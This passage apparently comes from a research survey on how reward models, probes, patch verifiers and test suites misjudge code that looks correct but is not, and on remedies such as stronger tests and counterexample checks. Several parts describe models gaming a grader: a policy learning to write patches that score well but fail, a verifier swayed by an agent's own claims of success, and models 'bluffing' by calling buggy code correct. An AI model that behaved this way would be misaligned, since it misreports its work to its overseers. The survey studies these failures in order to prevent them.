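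The contest repairs are a larger and probably fairer test. The best existing model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, got 88% of these pairs right, so in about one pair in eight it scored the faulty program at least as high as the correct one. Most models did worse on the GitHub fixes, but some of those labels may be wrong. They come from agreement among several language models, not from tests, and a language model wrote the task descriptions afterwards.

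On the nearly correct programs, 30 of the 45 existing models scored below 50%. With only 37 pairs, most of these results are hard to tell from guessing. Athene-RM-70B, for example, got 21 right and CodeScaler-8B got 16. But UltraRM-13B got only 6 right, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 tries. Even allowing for the number of models tested, something about the wrong programs probably led to their higher scores.

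Paul and colleagues conclude that most reward models can't distinguish degrees of partial correctness. That would explain scores near 50%, but not scores far below it. Writing style may partly explain the lower scores. They describe these programs as a mix of human-written and model-written code. If people wrote most of the correct programs and language models wrote most of the wrong ones, a reward model that favoured the style of language models would tend to choose the wrong program. It would then be relying on appearance, though not on resemblance to a reference solution. Nobody has tested this explanation on these pairs.

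Good results on pairs don't guarantee that a reward model can pick a correct program from a larger group. Athene-RM-70B had the highest average accuracy of the existing models across the whole benchmark. Paul and colleagues then had several models rank 40 Python solutions to each contest problem and measured how well each model placed fully correct programs in the top ten. Athene-RM-70B scored 29%, while CodeScaler-8B, a much smaller model trained for contest code, scored 96%.

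### Hidden-state probes

A reward model might detect small bugs because the language model inside it already distinguishes right code from wrong. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a signal of correctness in the hidden states of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it reads text.

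Their main method averages the hidden states of correct programs and subtracts the average for incorrect ones. The result, *v*, is a direction from "incorrect" to "correct". To score a new program with hidden state *h*, the probe measures how far *h* points in that direction:

score = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

The probe resembles a reward model with most of the training left out. The sequence-level model in *BOOSTAPR* also computes its score from a hidden state with a single layer, but its training adjusts the language model too, which the probe leaves unchanged.

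Ribeiro and colleagues made mutants of the reference solutions in HumanEval and BigCodeBench to isolate the effect of a bug. They used 20 kinds of edit, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b` or deleting a statement, and kept only mutants that failed the tests. This left 4,566 mutants for HumanEval and 27,928 for BigCodeBench. They fitted the probe on a tenth of the tasks, used another tenth to choose which layer of the model to read, and tested it on the rest.

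They then tested the same probe on a more practical task, choosing the correct program from four candidates. The wrong candidates were now separate failed attempts by language models, not edited copies. For comparison, they also fitted a probe on such failed attempts. The table gives averages over the four models and several ways of setting up the probe.

| Test | Chance | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
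|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution or mutant, fitted on mutants | 50% | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| One of four candidates, fitted on mutants | 25% | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| One of four candidates, fitted on failed attempts | 25% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

The first row shows that hidden states contain enough information to detect many one-edit bugs. A reward model built on a similar language model could learn to use that information. But the second row shows that a probe that separates correct programs from mutants can still be useless for choosing among separate attempts. On BigCodeBench, it did worse than chance. The choice of layer was part of the problem, but choosing it on BigCodeBench's own candidates raised the result only to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

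Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from its own broken copy and judging an independent attempt are different abilities. But the correct program in every mutant pair was the benchmark's original solution, so the probe may have detected only that someone had altered the code. The researchers tried to remove superficial clues by having a language model rewrite mutants while preserving their bugs, and the results hardly changed, at 81.7% and 71.1%. They rewrote only the wrong programs, though, so a probe that gave low scores to anything except the original would still pass this test. Ruling out that explanation would require testing the probe on rewritten correct programs.

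These results come from probes, so applying them to reward models is an inference. A reward model usually learns from failed attempts and then has to score near-copies. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't train a probe on failed attempts and then test it on the mutants.

### Patch verifiers that run no code

Developers often have a coding agent try to fix the same bug many times and then need to choose one patch. A patch verifier is a reward model that scores the finished attempts for this purpose, and many verifiers do so without running the code.

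*R2E-Gym* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to read a bug report, a patch and the full record of how the agent produced it, and to answer YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES as a share of the two:

score = *P*(YES) / (*P*(YES) + *P*(NO))

The researchers ran their agent 26 times on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. At least one attempt was right for 64.4% of the issues, which is the score a perfect verifier would have reached. They also trained versions of the verifier that received less information, to see what it relied on.

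| What the verifier reads | Attempts judged correctly | Issues fixed by its top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and record without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The agent fixed 34.4% of the issues in a single attempt, so even the patch-only verifier helped a little. *R2E-Gym* concludes that the full verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, its running commentary on what it is doing. In one failed attempt that the verifier accepted, the network's attention was highest on the agent's statements that its fix worked.

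The table gives only modest support for that conclusion. Removing the agent's thoughts lowered the score by 1.4 percentage points, or seven issues. Removing the whole record lowered it more, but the record also contains the output of commands the agent ran, which can include test results. A verifier that uses this output is using real evidence. The agent's commentary is also a different kind of clue from resemblance to correct code, and is closer to the comments that made prompted judges more lenient.

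A grader that reads only the patch can also miss a change that looks right but breaks code in another file. According to *Dockerless* (2026), a line of trained verifiers scores patches from a fixed prompt without inspecting the rest of the project. Its own verifier searches the project with tools before giving a verdict. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that grading without running the code is sometimes sensitive to style instead of function, but this is a general remark about such methods, not a measured rate.

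Looking at more code doesn't prevent every mistake. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a prompted model explored the project and compared an agent's patch with the correct one. It sometimes noticed that the patches behaved differently but wrongly decided that the difference wouldn't affect the tests. Other errors came from guessing what a library function did from its name. Because the model was prompted rather than trained for this task, its errors only suggest mistakes that a trained verifier might make.

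### When the scored model keeps changing

A clone detector normally scans code that people wrote without the detector in mind. A reward model, like a fixed similarity reward, scores programs from a model that is being trained to raise that score. If it overrates some wrong programs, the model can learn to produce more of them. This is the one difference that makes the weakness more likely to matter in a reward model, and it can matter even if the reward model has a low error rate on a fixed set of programs.

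The programs a reward model scores also become less like those it learned from. Masud and colleagues note that learned evaluators may drift as models change, while a compiler or a test gives the same verdict whichever model wrote the code. The reward models in *BOOSTAPR* learned from patches written before reinforcement learning began, then scored patches from a model that changed over 300 steps.

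Tests on programs altered to mislead a grader give some evidence of what could go wrong. Venkatkrishna and colleagues took pairs of correct and incorrect programs and made the incorrect ones look better and the correct ones look worse, using the kinds of changes known to sway language-model judges. When Paul and colleagues tested reward models on the Python pairs, Athene-RM-8B chose the correct program 47% of the time, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B 58% and CodeScaler-8B 75%. Themis-RM-32B did best, at 83%.

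The Skywork model had scored 98.9% on hand-made bugs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The altered programs solve harder problems, and Paul and colleagues don't give results for the same programs before the changes. So the test shows that several reward models do poorly on such programs, but not how much of that is due to the programs' appearance.

Real tests showed that the reward model in *BOOSTAPR* did more good than harm. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in SWE-RL, probably helped. With both reward models, progress levelled off after about 250 steps, and Li, Wang and colleagues warn that training for longer risks overfitting. They don't report whether the reward kept rising after the solve rate stopped improving, which would have been a sign that the model was learning to write patches that scored well but didn't work.

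## How can one find out whether a grader is fooled, and what reduces the risk?

To find out whether a grader accepts wrong look-alikes, one has to give it some and count its mistakes. Several experiments have done part of this, but most left something out. Dristi and Dwyer's benchmark, for example, had almost no correct close copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues rewrote only the wrong programs. A fuller test has six steps:

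1. Choose tasks whose reference solutions pass a strong test suite, since some benchmark solutions fail even their own tests, as Crupi and colleagues found.
2. For each task, collect correct close copies, correct programs written another way, wrong look-alikes, and wrong programs that look different.
3. Run every program on many inputs, and discard any that doesn't behave as intended.
4. Measure how closely each program resembles the reference, with a formula other than the grader's own, and sort the programs by a cut-off fixed in advance.
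5. Have the grader score every program, using a pass mark chosen on other tasks.
6. Report the error rate for each of the four groups, and how often the correct program in a matched pair gets the higher score.

Renaming variables produces correct close copies, and programming contests supply correct programs written in many ways. The wrong look-alikes should include both mutants and failed attempts, because a grader that detects one kind may miss the other. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a code-search benchmark, takes its hard negatives from attempts at the same problem that failed when run. When there are too few of these, it uses correct solutions that don't fit the search, such as ones in the wrong programming language. Those are reasonable negatives for search, but a grader of correctness should accept them.

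A matched pair consists of a correct and a wrong program for the same task. If the grader compares programs with a reference solution, the correct program shouldn't be the reference itself, which would always get a perfect score. Pairing a wrong look-alike with a correct program written another way, such as the version of `total` that subtracts (0.95) with the one that calls `sum` (0.47), is a harder and more useful test. The share of pairs in which the correct program scores higher doesn't depend on the pass mark, and a grader that guessed would get half of them right.

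### Why one average hides the failure

Suppose a test set has 450 correct programs that closely resemble the reference solution, 450 wrong programs that look different from it, 50 correct programs that look different, and 50 wrong programs that look similar. A grader that relies entirely on resemblance is right about the first 900 and wrong about the last 100, so its accuracy is 90% even though it accepts every wrong look-alike. With 250 programs in each group, its accuracy would be 50%, but a grader that accepted or rejected everything would also score 50%, so error rates must be reported separately for each group to distinguish the three graders.

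In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in tests that coding agents write. They ran the agents' tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, using each task's official tests to decide which patches were correct. The tests that GPT-5.6-sol wrote rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. Its tests detected the original bug, rejected every wrong patch and accepted every right one on just 9.2% of the tasks, the highest share among the 12 agent configurations.

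Accuracy on program pairs can mislead in the same way. On the longest programs in *CodeWalk*, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy averaged 72%, with 99% on non-equivalent pairs and 46% on equivalent ones.

### Edits that change nothing

Kapoor and Khan's power-of-two program returns 1 if `n < 2`. Changing the check to `n <= 2` breaks the program, but changing it to `n <= 1` makes no difference for whole numbers. The second edit produces an equivalent mutant, an edited program that behaves exactly like the original. A grader should accept it, but a test that counts every mutant as wrong would record that as a false acceptance.

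*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants are equivalent, meaning they behave the same as the original program. If nobody removed them, a perfect grader would appear to accept that share of the supposedly wrong programs.

Whether a mutant is equivalent can also depend on which inputs the task allows. If the loop in `gcd` runs while `b > 0` instead of `b != 0`, nothing changes unless an input is negative. Given 18 and −12, the original Java function returns 6 and the mutant returns 18.

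No general method can recognise every equivalent mutant. Kapoor and Khan avoided the problem by keeping only mutants that failed a test, but this also discards real bugs that the tests miss, so the remaining mutants are the easier ones to detect.

A trained detector can help recover some of those bugs. Shu and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models beat both older methods and models that were prompted without fine-tuning. The best model took about 0.04 seconds per pair of Java methods, compared with 2.4 seconds for the best compiler-based method. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that a language model alone found 47% of the equivalent mutants, and that adding a simple rule-based filter raised this to 96%, with 95% precision. The paper attributes these high figures to the kind of mutants its system produces, so they may not hold for other kinds.

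### Labels that running the code does not confirm

Existing datasets need the same check. When *CodeWalk* reran Higo's pairs of Java methods, its two test-generation methods both confirmed the label for 994 of the 1,342 pairs labeled equivalent, but only 159 of the 852 labeled non-equivalent.

This doesn't show that the other 693 labels are wrong. Higo had selected methods that passed each other's generated tests, so any differences between them were hard to trigger. One of the two confirmation checks also reused tests of this kind. But nobody can be sure that a grader is wrong to call two methods equivalent without an input on which they disagree. The researchers also ran a sample of the pairs that BigCloneBench labels as clones. They didn't use that collection because, in most of the sampled pairs, the two pieces of code behaved differently.

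A test suite with gaps causes the opposite problem, because wrong programs that pass it get counted as correct. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading coding agents, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In one task, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on, but the original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion had passed.

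More tests don't necessarily help. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) compared programs with language models' rewrites of them on many generated inputs. On average, 21.7% of the rewrites that behaved differently still passed the datasets' own tests. APPS has far more tests per problem than HumanEval or MBPP, but its tests missed slightly more of these rewrites.

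Tests designed to defeat wrong solutions can do much better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 patches that had passed its programming-contest tests to the contest site's official judge, which runs a full set of hidden tests. Only 4 (1.9%) failed.

### How many accepted programs are correct?

Suppose that 30% of 1,000 candidate programs are correct, and that a grader accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 285 of the 300 correct programs and 280 of the 700 wrong ones, so the share of accepted programs that are correct is

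285 / (285 + 280) ≈ 0.50

Only about half of the programs it accepts are correct, even though it rejects very few correct ones.

The 40% is itself an average over different kinds of wrong program. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of wrong look-alikes and 10% of other wrong programs. The overall rate is then 40% if 300 of the 700 wrong programs are look-alikes, but it changes with the mix:

| Look-alikes among the 700 wrong programs | Wrong programs accepted | Accepted programs that are correct |
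|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 (20%) | 67% |
| 300 | 280 (40%) | 50% |
| 600 | 490 (70%) | 37% |

The grader is the same in every row. A developer who measured it on the first mix and then used it on the last would expect two thirds of the accepted programs to be correct, but only slightly more than one third would be. As models improve, they may shift the mix towards look-alikes, but they also write more correct programs, which shifts the mix the other way.

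In practice, the share of correct programs can be lower still. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to check patches by writing tests. On SWE-PolyBench, a set of real software issues, it accepted 11.3% of the wrong patches, but only 26.8% of the patches it accepted were correct. If it accepted 80% of the correct patches, these figures imply about 19 wrong patches for every correct one.

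### Stronger tests and generated inputs

The most direct remedy is to run the code on a strong test suite. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified in two stages. In the first, a language model wrote new tests, including some for lines relevant to the fix that its initial tests hadn't run. In the second, it wrote wrong patches that passed the original tests, then added tests to reject those that also passed the new tests. The new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 198 of the 500 tasks after the first stage, and in 251 after the second. Wrong look-alikes are therefore useful for improving a test suite as well as for checking a grader.

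This cost about $5 per strengthened task, and it requires a reference patch and a working copy of the project. Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. When the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 with new tests that required some peculiarity of the developers' patch, and they corrected or removed those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overly strict test can favour programs that resemble a reference solution the programmer never saw. Running code therefore doesn't completely remove the bias towards look-alikes.

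If nobody has written down the expected outputs, a grader can run the candidate and a reference solution on generated inputs and compare the results. Here too, a difference isn't always an error. In an audit called PatchDiff, Wu and colleagues report that 260 of 877 accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patch in generated tests. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 unclear. The task description often doesn't specify which behaviour is right, so this method needs human time as well as computing time.

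*HyClone* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) detected clones in two stages. A language model first judged whether two Python functions were equivalent. If it judged that they were not, the model generated inputs for each function, and the system ran both functions on them. The system classified the functions as clones if their outputs matched on at least 80% of each function's inputs. The table shows the results with 16 inputs.

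| Model | Clones found: model alone | Clones found: with execution | Non-clones accepted: model alone | Non-clones accepted: with execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 81% | 1% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 85% | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 85% | 13% | 20% |

Running the code greatly reduced false rejections but increased false acceptances, because the system ran only the pairs that the model had rejected and so could never overturn a mistaken acceptance. To catch wrong look-alikes, it would have to run the accepted pairs as well. It would also need a stricter rule than 80%, since a mutant that fails on one input in ten would pass.

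Suitable inputs can also be difficult to generate. *Challenges of the dynamic detection of functionally similar code fragments* (2012) reports that running code on random inputs, which had worked for the Linux kernel, produced no significant results on a varied set of Java systems.

### Training models to write better tests

Coding agents often write tests for their own patches, but a misunderstanding of the task can produce a wrong patch and a test that accepts it. Mohsin and colleagues addressed this by rewarding tests that catch mutants. In training, the model writes a patch and a test for it. The system then creates wrong variants of the patch and adds failed patches from the model's other attempts. The test earns

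reward = (share of wrong patches detected) + 0.5 if it detects all of them − penalty

The penalty is 0.5 if the test accepts an incorrect patch from the model, and 0.25 if it rejects a correct one. A larger, separate reward depends on whether the patch is correct.

The median test contained no assertions (statements that check a result) before training and 11 afterwards. Without assertions, it couldn't reject a patch for producing the wrong output. On a fixed set of patches, reinforcement learning raised the share of wrong patches rejected from 73.0% to 87.4% and the share of correct patches accepted from 72% to 80%, so the tests became better at telling the two apart, not just stricter.

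They worked best on the kinds of bug they had met in training:

| Wrong patches | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Mutants with familiar kinds of edit | 91% |
| Mutants with new kinds of edit | 84% |
| Mutants from a model not used in training | 79% |
| Failed repairs by other models | 74% |

A grader can thus look better on familiar mutants than it will be on real mistakes. The method also needs a runnable project and reliable tests for each training task, and it must run each new test on many variants.

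*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to write a test without seeing the patch and another to write the patch. The second agent revises the patch when the test fails, but can't change the test. With an untrained Qwen model in both roles, the tests lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified issues fixed from 61.2% to 57.3%. With tests written by GPT-5.6-sol instead, the share was 65.3%.

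Much of the difference comes from the quality of the tests. A bad test can lead the repair agent to replace a correct patch with a wrong one. Only 22.2% of the untrained model's tests failed on the original bug and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6-sol's. After Tao and colleagues trained both agents, 62.2% of the tests met this standard and the system fixed 72.6% of the issues. The trained repair agent fixed 68.3% without tests, so feedback from the better tests added about 4 percentage points.

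Among the attempts that needed revision, the repair agent took 13 extra turns on average. Writing the test was a separate cost.

### Requiring a counterexample

A judge that rejects a correct program can always invent a reason. One safeguard is to make it supply a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong output, and then run the program on that input. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the example of a function that should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression:

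```python
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 2) * d
    return tn
```

The correct version has `n - 1`. The fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2 is 9, but this program returns 7. A judge can prove the program wrong by giving the input `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`.

A correct program has no valid counterexample, so this rule prevents false rejections as long as the reference is right. False acceptances remain possible, because no single input can prove that a program is correct. If training rewards the verdict "correct" without checking it, the model may learn to label buggy programs correct, which Bottman and Oblomkov call bluffing.

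Suppose the reward is *b* for saying "correct" and *r* for a valid counterexample, and the model's counterexamples are valid with probability *p*. On a buggy program, bluffing always earns *b*, while looking for the bug earns *pr* on average. Bluffing therefore pays better when

*pr* < *b*

One of the code models tested began with *p* = 0.735. If both rewards are 1, looking for the bug earns 0.735 on average and bluffing earns 1. For looking to at least match bluffing on average, the reward for a valid counterexample must be at least 1/0.735, or about 1.36.

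Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule with two small code models, and also on logic puzzles and on mathematics problems that the model could decline to answer. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. At a ratio of 0.95, both code models ended up calling almost every buggy program correct. In some logic-puzzle runs with the ratio just below 1, the model improved fast enough during training to recover.

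Too large a reward for counterexamples causes the opposite error, calling correct programs buggy. Before this training, the two code models recognised 80% and 74% of the correct programs. With *pr*/*b* at 2 they recognised 79% and 78%, but at 3 only 45% and 52%. Rewarding the verdict "buggy" on buggy programs also made the models more likely to give it on correct ones. A system that runs every counterexample could ignore these false alarms, since no counterexample to a correct program would work.

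The check needs a program that runs and a way to know the right output. Bottman and Oblomkov used a reference solution. Without one, a person could work out the expected result for a single input, which is usually easier than reviewing the whole program.

### Where the code cannot run

All these remedies depend on running code, and the tools for this are much weaker in some languages than in others. After training on Python alone, Tao and colleagues' test-writing agent produced tests that failed on the bug and passed on the fix for 66.7% of Rust tasks and 58.3% of C++ tasks, but only 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

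A grader can sometimes run code in a simulator instead of the real environment. *EnvTrace* (2025) uses a simulated instrument to evaluate code that controls synchrotron beamlines, which direct intense X-rays at a sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 80% in the simulation but only about 50% on CodeBLEU, because its programs were often valid but written differently from the reference. Athene-v2 scored about 60% on CodeBLEU although its code contained serious errors, such as wrong function names. Someone has to build the simulator, and it can reveal errors only in the behaviour it models.

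When even a simulator isn't available, training on hard negatives can make a similarity score or a learned grader less likely to accept wrong look-alikes. Developers can also run the six-step test on similar code that does run. The error rates may differ on the code they need to grade, but the test would at least show whether the grader can distinguish a working program from a broken copy.
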